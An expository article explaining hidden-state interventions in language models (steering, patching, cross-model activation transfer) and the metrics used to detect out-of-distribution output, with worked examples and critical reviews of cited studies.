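# Hidden-State Intervention in Language Models and Out-of-Distribution Token Behaviour

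## What a hidden-state intervention changes inside a language model

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. To produce each token, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called hidden states, or activations. A hidden-state intervention changes some of these numbers directly while the model runs. The prompt and the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same, and the rest of the computation continues from the changed values. Researchers intervene to find out what a hidden state encodes, to push a model's output towards some property such as cheerfulness, or to pass information from one model to another without writing it out as text. An intervention sometimes leads to out-of-distribution token behaviour, in which the model produces tokens or patterns that it would hardly ever produce by itself, such as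 a word repeated over and over or a fluent paragraph about the wrong city.

### From a sentence to the next token

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses the unfinished sentences "The Colosseum is in" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" as a pair. Given the first sentence, a language model starts by splitting it into tokens, the units of text in its fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word or part of one. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then looks up each token's row in its embedding matrix, a table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. That row is the first hidden state at the token's position.

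The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block mixes in information from the same position and from earlier ones, never from later ones, which is how the vector at "in" comes to carry something about the Colosseum. The feedforward block works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out; with normalisation left aside, one layer computes

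x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + Feedforward(x_mid)

The residual stream is the running sum of the token embedding and the outputs of the layers so far. Later layers receive only this sum, so a vector that a researcher adds reaches them in the same form as an ordinary layer's output.

In current models, each block works on a normalised copy of the stream. The common method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Llama 2 and similar models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both methods remove the vector's overall size, so doubling every entry leaves the block's input unchanged. The relative sizes of vectors added together still matter. If an intervention adds a vector ten times as long as the hidden state and at right angles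 to it, the normalised copy points almost entirely in the added vector's direction, and the original state's contribution to that copy shrinks to about a tenth of its former size.

After the last layer the model normalises the vector at the final position once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

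p(token k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose, with invented numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, that the logits are 6 for "Rome", 4 for "Italy" and 1 for "Paris". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 88, 12 and 0.6 per cent. If an intervention raises the logit of "Paris" to 5, its probability rises to about 24 per cent, while "Rome" remains the most probable token at 67 per cent. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it prints "Rome" with or without the intervention. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so after the intervention it prints "Paris" about one time in four.

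Softmax never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero, and a hidden-state intervention does not add tokens to the vocabulary. An unusual token is therefore one that already had a very small probability in that context, which the intervention raised substantially. The program appends each chosen token to the text and runs the model again to choose the next, so one unusual token becomes part of the context for all later tokens and can affect them.

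### Ways of altering a hidden state

To intervene, a researcher picks a layer and a position, replaces the vector h computed there with a new vector h′, and lets the remaining layers run. Forms of intervention differ in how they make h′.

An additive intervention changes the hidden state h to h′ = h + λv, so the original state remains in full as part of the sum. When v is a fixed vector meant to change some property of the output, the method is called activation steering, v is the steering vector, and λ is the steering strength. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of a fixed v on the output also depends on the hidden state it is added to and on what the later layers compute from the sum.

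Replacement discards the original hidden state and puts a new vector r in its place, so h′ = r. The vector r may come from another run of the same model, which is called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting activations in one run with stored activations from a run on a different input. Patching with the two landmarks takes three runs. In the first, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores a hidden state. In the second, it processes "The Colosseum is in" without intervention, for comparison. The third repeats the Colosseum prompt with the stored state in place of the model's own, and the researcher checks whether "Paris" displaces "Rome". The vector r can also come from a second model, the sender, often through a learned map that translates the sender's states into vectors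 like the receiver's. Setting r to all zeros removes whatever the original state contributed.

Blending lies between the two: h′ = (1−α)h + αv. Setting α = 0 leaves h unchanged, and setting α = 1 replaces it with v. *Direct Semantic Communication Between Large Language Models via Vector Translation* (Yang and Eshraghian, 2025) blends translated vectors into a receiver with α = 0.3, so 70 per cent of the receiver's own state remains.

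These choices affect the new vector's length as well as its direction. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) combine the states of two models by sum, mean and replacement, and point out that a sum will be around twice as long as a typical state. That holds when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. A mean can be too short. For two equally long vectors at right angles, it is only 71 per cent of their length.

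A researcher can also patch part of a vector and leave the rest alone. For a single direction, given by a vector v of length one, Makelov and colleagues write

h′ = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

where p_A and p_B are the amounts of v in the states from prompts A and B (the dot products v·h_A and v·h_B). With two-number states, h_A = (3, 1) and h_B = (0, 4), patching the first coordinate gives h′ = (3, 4). Each half of that vector is real, but neither prompt produced the pair. Partial replacement can also be a matter of convenience. When a sender's states have 3,072 entries and the receiver's 4,096, the rule in Ramesh and Li keeps the receiver's first 1,024 entries and overwrites the others.

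The effect of an intervention depends as much on where it is applied as on its formula. Attention never draws on later positions, so a change at "Colosseum" can spread to "is" and "in" but not back to "The". A change after the last layer cannot spread to other positions because no attention blocks remain. It alters one next-token distribution and can affect the rest of the text only through the token the program then chooses. A change halfway through the layers can still be processed by many later ones, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives this as a reason for steering at layer 40.

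### Making a steering vector

The usual recipe for a steering vector is a subtraction. A researcher collects texts that show a property and texts that show its opposite, runs the model on all of them, records the hidden state at one layer for each, and takes the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels what the two groups have in common and leaves what differs on average, including any accidental difference. If the cheerful examples also happen to be shorter, v will partly reflect that difference in length. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, guard against this by using pairs of texts that differ mainly in the target property. They use 100 samples for each vector and record the state at the last token.

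*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes variations on this procedure. Activation Addition subtracts the states of a single pair of prompts and adds the result at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs and adds the resulting vector at every position during generation. Inference-Time Intervention shifts the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, rather than the full residual stream.

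*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a toy network that sorts hidden states of four numbers into classes A and B. The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with mean (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), with mean (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Subtracting the class B mean from the class A mean gives the vector that should turn B into A, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

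With a vector built this way, a strength λ of 1 moves the average B state exactly onto the average A state, and a strength of 5 moves it past the average A state by four times the distance between them. *From Behavior to Mechanism* instead scales the vector to length one before multiplying it by the strength. If the two averages are 10 units apart, a strength of 2 moves the state 2 units with that method and 20 units with the method in Braun and colleagues. Strengths from different papers therefore can't be compared without knowing the length of each vector.

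### Unusual states and unusual output

An intervention can make a hidden state unlike the model's natural states, which are those it produces from ordinary text. It can also make the output unlike the model's ordinary output. Either can happen without the other, though discussions of interventions often conflate them.

In the toy network, an unnatural state can produce an ordinary output. Adding the steering vector to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and no natural state has a negative fourth entry. The next layer has three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network answers "A" when the sum of their outputs is above zero. Natural A states activate the first or second unit, but the altered state activates only the third, which no natural state activates. That unit outputs 0.5, which is also the score of one of the natural A states, so the difference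 can't be detected from the answer or the score.

An intervention can change a hidden state without changing the model's output. The intermediate values h in a feedforward block affect the rest of the model only through their product with a matrix W. If a direction v is in the null space of W, meaning that Wv = 0, then W(h + λv) = Wh for every λ, so a researcher can move h any distance along v without affecting any token. Unnatural states are also easy to produce. Grant and colleagues prove that, for almost any shape the set of natural states might have, swapping single coordinates between natural states will eventually produce a state outside the set.

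Conversely, natural hidden states can produce unusual output. When a researcher patches the complete Eiffel Tower state into the Colosseum prompt, the inserted vector is natural because the model computed it from ordinary text, but the resulting "Paris" is a word the unaltered model would rarely put after "The Colosseum is in". Unusual output can also occur without an intervention. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of these methods, describes language confusion, in which a model switches to a language nobody asked for. When this happens in an unaltered model, all the hidden states that produce the switch are natural by definition.

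Whether a state is natural also depends on what it is compared with. The Eiffel Tower state is natural on its own, but the patch puts it beside states from a different prompt, a combination that may never arise from any text. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) applies a stricter standard to the computation after the intervention, requiring that the model's decision not depend on activity that is absent from natural runs with the same output. The toy network fails this standard even though its answer is correct.

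The claims about the state and the output therefore need separate checks. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checks the state by comparing the direction and length of altered and unaltered vectors. To check the output, researchers use measures such as KL divergence, which measures how much two next-token distributions differ, and perplexity, which reflects how poorly a model predicts a text.

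### What unusual output looks like, and when it matters

The mildest kind of out-of-distribution behaviour is a single improbable token in an otherwise normal sentence. A wrong name, such as "Paris" for "Rome", leaves the grammar intact. Repetition is easier to spot, whether of one word ("The Colosseum is in Rome Rome Rome") or a whole phrase. An intervention can also end the answer in mid-sentence by raising the logit of the special token that marks the end of a text.

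Altered content is hardest to notice when the text is fluent, because no single word looks out of place. Zhang and colleagues give a medical example in which researchers replace the model's internal representation of a patient with a male-associated vector. As expected, "Ms." becomes "Mr." in the generated case description, but the model's answer on whether the patient is at risk of depression also changes from yes to no. Braun and colleagues describe a related fault in which steered summaries include invented facts that suit the property the researcher wanted. Readers can detect such changes only by comparing the output with the source text or with the unaltered model's answer to the same prompt.

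Unusual output is sometimes what the researcher hopes to see. In the landmark experiment, "Paris" is evidence that the patched state carries the location. For someone studying a model, garbled output is a problem because almost any large disturbance might cause it. It is also a problem if the expected word appears by a route the model does not normally take. Someone trying to control a model worries about unintended changes. A steering vector for cheerfulness should change the tone of a summary and nothing else, so a summary that invents a happy ending is less useful even if every sentence reads well.

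Ramesh and Li want to connect two models through hidden states instead of text, because the sender must generate text token by token and each token preserves only a little of what the hidden state held. But if the receiver then gives a strange answer, the cause may be the sender's information or damage that the insertion did to the receiver's own computation. A close resemblance between the inserted vector and the receiver's natural states is not enough to tell which. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, therefore treat resemblance and usability as separate properties. They also run the receiver on a message that the sender has written in ordinary text. This text reference run shows what the receiver does with the sender's information without any change to its hidden states.

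## How changes in a model's output are measured

Most measures of unusual output start from two probability distributions, one from before the intervention and one from after, but they give different values for the size of the change. For example, suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The meeting is in", and only four tokens are possible: "Rome", "Milan", "Turin" and "Oslo". Their logits are 4, 2, 0 and −2, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.865, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.002. An intervention then raises only the logit of "Oslo", by 6. "Oslo" and "Rome" now each have a probability of 0.464, while "Milan" drops to 0.063 and "Turin" to 0.009.

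### KL divergence and its two directions

The KL divergence between distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_k P(k) ln(P(k)/Q(k))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much a probability distribution over tokens, P, differs from another, Q. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the token's probability under P divided by its probability under Q, and multiplies this by the probability under P. The divergence is the sum of these values over all tokens. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

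The change in the example is 0.61 nats when the original distribution comes first. Nearly all of this comes from the other three tokens, each of which lost 46 per cent of its probability, because "Oslo" has a weight of only 0.002 in the sum. The change is 2.16 nats when the altered distribution comes first, because "Oslo" then has a weight of 0.464 and its probability has risen more than two-hundredfold.

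The gap widens for rarer tokens. If "Oslo" had started with a logit of −12, a probability of about one in ten million, and the intervention had raised it to the same 0.464, KL(original‖altered) would be 0.62 nats and KL(altered‖original) 6.81. The first direction measures how much probability the model's usual tokens lost, and barely depends on how unlikely their replacement originally was. The second better detects rare tokens that have become likely, but gives little weight to ordinary tokens that the intervention has suppressed.

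Researchers often put the original distribution first when computing KL divergence. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses KL(original‖altered) to limit steering: at each step, the program picks the largest strength from a fixed list that keeps the divergence under a threshold. A threshold of 0.65 nats would allow both versions of "Oslo". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) treats a divergence of 12 or more as a sign that the intervention has disrupted the output too much for any intended token to remain likely. If the original model was certain of one token, a divergence of 12 nats means the altered model gives that token a probability of about six in a million. For 8 of the 10 pairs of prompts in that paper, the divergence rose almost linearly with strength, so two trial runs were enough to estimate the strength at which it would reach 12.

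Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the same quantity to set steering strength. They average KL(original‖altered) over neutral sentences and compare steering directions at the strengths where each reaches the same small value, so that no direction does better merely by disturbing the model more. They warn that equal divergence on neutral text does not guarantee equal disruption on the task itself.

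For very small changes, the two directions of KL agree. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the divergence is then roughly half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability. This approximation is inaccurate in the case that matters here. For "Oslo", it gives 0.04 nats, while the true KL(altered‖original) is 2.16 nats.

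### Surprisal, rank and entropy

KL divergence compares whole distributions. To judge the token that the altered model actually produced, a researcher can look up its surprisal under the unaltered model:

surprisal = −ln p_original(token | context)

"Rome" has a surprisal of 0.15 nats and "Oslo" has 6.1. A coarser measure is the token's rank in the unaltered model's probabilities, sorted from highest to lowest, which is 1 for "Rome" and 4 for "Oslo". *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) used ranks to compare chat models with the base models they were trained from. A position counts as unshifted if the chosen token ranks first under the base model, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) runs a complete text through the base model and reports the share of shifted tokens. The same calculation works for a hidden-state intervention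 if the text is generated with the intervention on and its tokens are then ranked with the intervention off.

A token's rank doesn't show how probable it is. After "My favourite city is", the tenth-ranked token may be an ordinary continuation, while after "The Colosseum is in" even the second may be very unlikely. Surprisal doesn't show how a token compares with the alternatives, and it can be high for every token in a context with many good continuations. Sampling also sometimes picks low-ranked tokens without any intervention, so both measures are hard to interpret without the same measurements on the unaltered model's own samples.

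Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H(P) = −Σ_k P(k) ln P(k)

In the example, entropy rises from 0.46 to 0.93 nats. The exponential of entropy, called the branching factor, is easier to picture because it is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. Here it rises from 1.6 to 2.5. But entropy does not depend on which tokens hold the probability. If an intervention swapped the probabilities of "Rome" and "Oslo", the entropy would stay at 0.46 nats, although the KL divergence would be 5.2 nats in both directions. Low entropy also doesn't show that a model is working properly, because a model repeating itself in a loop often gives its next token a very high probability.

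### Scores for a finished text

Perplexity turns surprisal into one number for a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_t ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)))

A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. The result depends on which model supplies the probabilities. A steered model that scores its own text with the vector still on will tend to give it a low perplexity, because the vector made those tokens likely. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) therefore removes the steering before scoring, and finds a mean perplexity of 2.27 for unsteered text and 2.48 for text under ordinary steering. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) scores all its texts with a separate model, OLMo2-13B.

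Absolute figures are of little use for comparing papers, and only the change within each paper is informative. *VISPA* (2026), which also steers models towards particular values, reports 13.98 for its unsteered baseline, six times the figure above, and 16.05 with steering.

Perplexity is a poor measure of quality when a model's output loops, because repetition improves the score while making the text worse. Suppose a five-token phrase has an average surprisal of 4 nats per token when it first appears, which is a perplexity of 55. The scoring model can then predict later copies from the context. If every later token has a surprisal of 0.1 nats, twenty copies of the phrase together have a perplexity of 1.3.

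Perplexity can be lower for broken text than for grammatical text. Among five examples in Macocco and colleagues, a passage that repeats "carrots are carrot" over and over has the lowest perplexity, 4.29. The highest, 50.31, is for "What is the sound of the carrot?", which is short and odd but grammatical. Across 48 combinations of model and method, including steering, fine-tuning and prompting, they found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and a judge model's fluency scores. A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words), had a correlation of 0.81 with those scores. It did well partly because the broken texts in their experiments mostly repeated the target concept, and they doubt that it would be sensitive enough to detect subtler faults.

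Perplexity can also stay low despite a serious error, because it averages over the text. If a model gives every token in a 100-token passage a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. Replacing one token with one that has a probability of 0.001, perhaps the name of a wrong city, raises it only to 1.19. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for copying strings of zeros and ones. For a broad class of language models, if a model copies some endless string with complete certainty at every length, it must copy some other strings wrongly, even though its average surprisal on the correct answer tends to zero as those strings get longer. They observed this pattern in Gemma 3 4B with a string of zeros that ends in a one.

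Measures of repetition count loops directly. Distinct-2 is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the total number of pairs:

Distinct-2 = different word pairs / all word pairs

Distinct-2 is the number of different adjacent word pairs in a text divided by the total number of pairs. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has nine pairs, six of them different, so its Distinct-2 is 0.67. Ten copies of the sentence in a row have 99 pairs but only seven different ones, which lowers the value to 0.07. A repetition rate is usually the share of word sequences that repeat an earlier one; Rep-3 and Rep-4 measure this for sequences of three and four words. All of these measures depend on length, since even good prose reuses more of its word pairs as it goes on. They also don't detect nonsense that doesn't repeat, so a list of random words can have a Distinct-2 of 1.

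Response length is the crudest measure and one of the most useful, because it can reveal answers that stop too early or never finish. The spread of lengths matters as well as the mean, because a set of answers split evenly between 10 and 190 tokens has the same mean as a set of ordinary 100-token answers. *VISPA* reports length together with repetition, perplexity and the rate of gibberish.

Researchers ask another language model to score the text for faults that counting can't detect. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) uses three separate scores from 0 to 2 and combines them with a harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. If any score is zero, the total is zero, so broken text scores zero however well it expresses the intended concept. The final score for a concept is its best across all steering strengths, so it does not show how quickly the text deteriorates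 at other strengths.

That judge is also instructed not to penalise a response for ending mid-sentence, because the experiment cuts every response at a fixed number of tokens. Its score therefore cannot be used to detect an intervention that makes the model stop too soon, which is one reason to record response length separately.

Judge models make mistakes, so Macocco and colleagues checked theirs by scoring 1,200 continuations themselves. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.78 for the presence of the concept and 0.62 for fluency, but only 0.46 for whether the text followed the instruction. For the prompt "Explain a belief", for example, the judge gave full marks to a definition of the word "belief", but the human raters wanted an explanation of a particular belief.

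### Choosing what to compare the output with

All the comparisons so far treat the unaltered model as the standard. This is reasonable for a steering vector that should change only the tone of a text, but wrong when the intervention is meant to give the model new information.

Suppose the organisers have moved the meeting to Oslo, and a sender model has read this but the receiver has not. A researcher inserts the sender's hidden state into the receiver, and the probability of "Oslo" rises to 0.464, as before. KL(altered‖original) is 2.16 nats. If a faulty insertion instead raises "Turin" to about the same probability, the divergence is only 1.26 nats, because the receiver originally gave "Turin" a higher probability than "Oslo". The divergence from the uninformed receiver's output is therefore smaller for the wrong answer than for the right one.

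In a text reference run, the receiver reads the sender's message as ordinary text. Suppose this raises the logit of "Oslo" to 7 and its probability to 0.946. The reference distribution is then 5.6 nats from the uninformed one, so a successful insertion should also be far from the uninformed one. The insertion that favours "Oslo" is 0.90 nats from the reference and the one that favours "Turin" is 4.16, which reverses their order by distance from the uninformed receiver.

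The same idea works for steering when a prompt can ask for the property that the vector should produce. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a system prompt that tells it to be dishonest, then tries to restore honesty by steering. The standard for comparison is the same model with an honest system prompt and no steering. The paper compares the meaning of the two sets of responses, requires the steered ones to keep at least 90 per cent of the standard's coherence score, and measures how well the honestly prompted model predicts the steered text.

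A text reference run has weaknesses too. The sender may omit or poorly express something its hidden state contained. In Zhang and Xin, the receiver with the text message gets the message and the question, while the receiver with the inserted state gets the whole original prompt, so the runs differ in more than how the information is sent. The receiver must also be able to use the message, and in their small Pythia models the text did not help either.

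Even a good reference cannot show why an output differs from it. The receiver's output might differ because the message was wrong, because any inserted vector would have disturbed the computation, or because the program has a bug. Zhang and Xin use a separate control for each explanation.

Self-injection puts the receiver's own hidden state back in the same place, so any change in the output points to a fault in the code. Inserting a random vector of the same length as the receiver's state tests whether any vector of that length would have the same effect. The shuffled control inserts the translated state from a different example. This state comes through the same translation map as the real message and resembles it in general character, but its content is wrong. If the real state brings the receiver closer to the text reference and the shuffled one does not, the content of the message is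 responsible. If both push it away by the same amount, the insertion itself is probably causing the damage. Zhang and Xin also replace the state with zeros to measure the harm from losing the receiver's own state.

Random vectors can have more effect than one might expect. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patches hidden states into LLaMA 3.1 8B as it solves mathematical word problems. The control turns each patched state h away from its original direction while keeping its length:

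h̃ = ‖h‖(c·ĥ + √(1 − c²)·û)

Here ĥ is the direction of the real state, û is a random direction at right angles to it, and c sets how much of the real direction remains. The control covers about 65,000 patches that had succeeded with the real state. Success declined steadily as c fell, but at c = 0, where only the state's length was preserved, 20.7 per cent of the patches still succeeded. Most of the successes therefore depended on the state's content. Because the control leaves out patches that had failed, it doesn't measure how often a random vector would make one of those succeed.

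Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so comparing a steering vector with a random vector of the same length is not always enough. Sadeghi and Becker instead compare each steering direction with a random one that produces the same KL divergence on neutral text. This rules out the explanation that the steering direction works only because it disturbs the model more.

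### One step on fixed text, or a whole response

A researcher can measure an intervention on an existing text or let the altered model write its own. In the first case, called teacher forcing, the model receives a question with a prepared answer and makes its predictions for every position in a single pass. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, no prediction then depends on tokens the model chose earlier. The altered and unaltered models receive exactly the same context, so their predictions are directly comparable, and the comparison takes little compute. Teacher forcing also removes the main way small errors grow.

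In free generation, if an intervention gives each token a 1 per cent chance of being badly wrong, 63 per cent of 100-token responses will contain at least one such token, and everything after it has to continue from the mistake. For the divergence of a whole response, Entesari and colleagues write

KL(altered‖original) = Σ_t E[KL_t(altered‖original)]

where KL_t is the divergence at token t and the average E runs over contexts that the altered model wrote itself. Measuring the same KL_t on text from the unaltered model gives a different sum, because it leaves out the contexts that only the altered model would reach. Entesari and colleagues prove that for small interventions on the last hidden state, a simple estimate from the unaltered model's text gives nearly the right gradient (the direction in which the total changes fastest). They give no such guarantee for large ones.

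Even when summed correctly, KL divergence can understate the effect of an intervention that causes repetition. Once a phrase has repeated several times, the unaltered model also assigns a high probability to another repetition, so its next-token distribution moves closer to the altered model's and each further copy adds little to the sum. A loop can therefore have a modest KL divergence per token for the same reason that it has a low perplexity.

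Experiments with free generation suggest that a model's output depends on how much steering is applied over time. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered Gemma 2-2B away from toxic language at varying shares of token positions, and perplexity and repetition rose as the share increased. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that the effects of steering at every step can compound across layers and over time, and proposes changing the model's stored information about the prompt once instead.

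Some tests let a steered model write freely, but from a start that it produced without steering. In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, the steered model continues the beginnings of solutions that had failed or run too long, and the share of correct continuations rises from 26.6 to 66.0 per cent. This result doesn't show what the same vector would do if it were active from the first token.

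Errors have even longer to build up in a conversation. Herbster and colleagues measure the share of sentences that closely resemble one from an earlier turn, and the share of four-word sequences that have already appeared. They also report both shares for the unsteered model, because both rise naturally as a conversation gets longer.

### Predicting quality from entropy and KL divergence

Judge models are costly and sometimes wrong, which makes it attractive to detect failed steering from the model's own numbers. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, tested two such indicators. One is the branching factor, computed over the most probable tokens and averaged over the response. The other measures whether steering has moved the hidden state towards the tokens that the steering vector itself favours. To find those tokens,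 they apply the unembedding matrix directly to the steering vector, which gives a distribution q. They do the same to the hidden state before and after steering, giving p and p̂, and compute

D = KL(p‖q) − KL(p̂‖q)

A positive D means that steering brought the state's distribution closer to the vector's own. The comparison with q matters because a higher branching factor can mean either that the model gained sensible new options or that its probabilities flattened into noise.

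One study steered Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters towards nine concepts, such as London, anger and weddings. Each response continued the words "I think" for 30 tokens. The steering vectors came either from differences between averages or from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states into separate features. Steering either added the vector to the hidden state or rotated the hidden state towards it without changing its length. Two judge models scored each text for the concept and for coherence, and the product of the two scores, from 0 to 1, was the measure of success.

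One pair of examples illustrates why Jafari and colleagues use both indicators. When they steered the larger model towards Christianity, rotation at strength 100 and addition at strength 260 gave almost identical branching factors, but rotation scored 0.22 and addition 0.11. The KL indicator shifted clearly only with rotation. They picked these examples by hand, so the pair does not show how often this pattern holds.

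The broader test used 1,152 combinations of model, concept, method and strength. Jafari and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the judges' scores from the indicators, and tested it on combinations it had not seen. It explained 47 per cent of the variance in the scores from ChatGPT-4o-mini and 54 per cent for Gemini-Flash-2.5. Steering strength was also an input, and the paper gives no result for strength alone, so it is unknown how much entropy and KL divergence contributed to the predictions. The forest's inputs summarised all 30 tokens, so this test did not check the paper's conclusion that the signals can predict the outcome before the text is complete.

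The two judges, Gemini and ChatGPT, ranked the texts similarly, but Gemini gave higher scores on average. Across 72 test conditions, their scores had a correlation of 0.84, with an average of 0.40 for Gemini and 0.22 for ChatGPT. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that falls when one judge scores consistently higher than the other, was 0.23 on the raw scores and rose to 0.85 after Jafari and colleagues put both judges on a common scale. With a fixed pass mark, many texts would therefore pass with one judge and fail with the other. All the evidence comes from one model family and one short prompt, and a long phrase has little room to start repeating within 30 tokens.

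## Inserting one model's hidden state directly into another

The simplest way to pass a hidden state between models is to copy it without translating it. Ramesh and Li tested this with two games in which the sender model's prompt contains information that the receiver model needs. In Countries, the sender's prompt is a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and the receiver's prompt asks which country Alice is in. In Tip Sheets, the sender's prompt describes how three companies are doing, and the receiver has to choose one to invest in.

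The sender runs as far as layer 26, and the program takes the hidden state a at its last token. The receiver also runs to layer 26 and pauses. The program then changes the receiver's last-token state b to one of these:

sum: a + b

mean: (a + b)/2

replacement: a

The receiver's remaining layers then process the result. Inserting at layer 26 leaves only two of them in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, and six in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. Ramesh and Li chose layer 26 after testing every pair of layers from 1 to 30 on the same two games, so their scores may be a little higher than they would be on new prompts.

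### Results with two copies of one model

The main experiment used two copies of the same model, with 100 prompts for Countries and 70 for Tip Sheets. The figures are percentages of correct answers, meaning those that matched the expected text exactly.

| Method | Countries, 3B | Countries, 8B | Tip Sheets, 3B | Tip Sheets, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0 | 2 | 38.6 | 54.3 |
| Text message | 69 | 77 | 74.3 | 85.7 |
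| Sum | 34 | 71 | 50.0 | 85.7 |
| Mean | 36 | 70 | 80.0 | 92.9 |
| Replacement | 78 | 83 | 90.0 | 95.7 |
| One model with both prompts | 84 | 86 | 100 | 100 |

The receiver almost never names the right country without the inserted state, so its correct answers in Countries must come from that state. Replacement does best in every column. In Countries, it beats the sum by 44 points with the 3B model but only 12 with the 8B model, and the paper does not explain why mixing hurts the larger model so much less.

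With 100 prompts, a score of 78 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The paper gives an interval only half a point wide, which can't reflect the number of prompts. Replacement's lead over the sum is therefore secure for the 3B model and borderline for the 8B model. Its lead over a text message, 9 points for the 3B model and 6 for the 8B model, could be due to chance.

The paper measures accuracy but not the next-token distribution. On the 64 of 100 prompts where the 3B receiver fails with the mean, it may be naming the wrong country in a normal sentence, giving the right country in the wrong format, or producing nonsense. All three would count as the same error, although only some are out-of-distribution token behaviour.

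### Why replacement might work better

Ramesh and Li suggest that replacement works best because it always gives the receiver a vector from its own activation space, while a sum or a mean probably does not. Their example is that the sum is too long. They also suppose that overwriting the receiver's last-token state does little harm, because the earlier positions still hold most of what the receiver needs. The paper reports no measurements of the combined vectors that would test these hypotheses.

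Length can't be the whole explanation, because in Countries the mean does about as badly as the sum with both models. The mean is half the sum, so it points in the same direction, and it is never longer than the longer of the two states. Because of normalisation, the first block after the insertion receives essentially the same input in both cases, and the two runs differ only once that block adds its output to the stream. The sum is twice as long, so the same addition changes its direction only about half as much. This may matter in Tip Sheets, where the 3B model scores 80 per cent with the mean and 50 per cent with the sum. In Countries, the problem seems to be mixing the two states at all.

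By layer 26 of 28, the receiver's last-token state is probably already biased towards the answer it would have given without the sender's fact. Replacement may work better than a sum or a mean because it removes this bias instead of leaving it to compete with the sender's information. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from the paper's, which involves unusual vectors.

Replacing the receiver's hidden state with the sender's is guaranteed to supply the kind of vector the receiver itself produces only when the sender and receiver are the same model and the state is inserted at the layer it was taken from.

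### A second test with much lower scores

In *KVComm*, Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) built their own versions of both games and found almost no benefit in Countries. They used 200 questions and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct answer. With two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sum, mean and replacement all scored 0.00. A text exchange scored 0.58, and one model given both prompts scored 0.62. With the 3B model, replacement scored 0.01.

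This is an inexact replication, since the prompts and scoring differ and the models are instruction-tuned. The paper also does not state the layer at which it inserts the states, and a poor choice could account for much of the gap. But a method that drops from 83 per cent to zero under a similar set-up is at least fragile.

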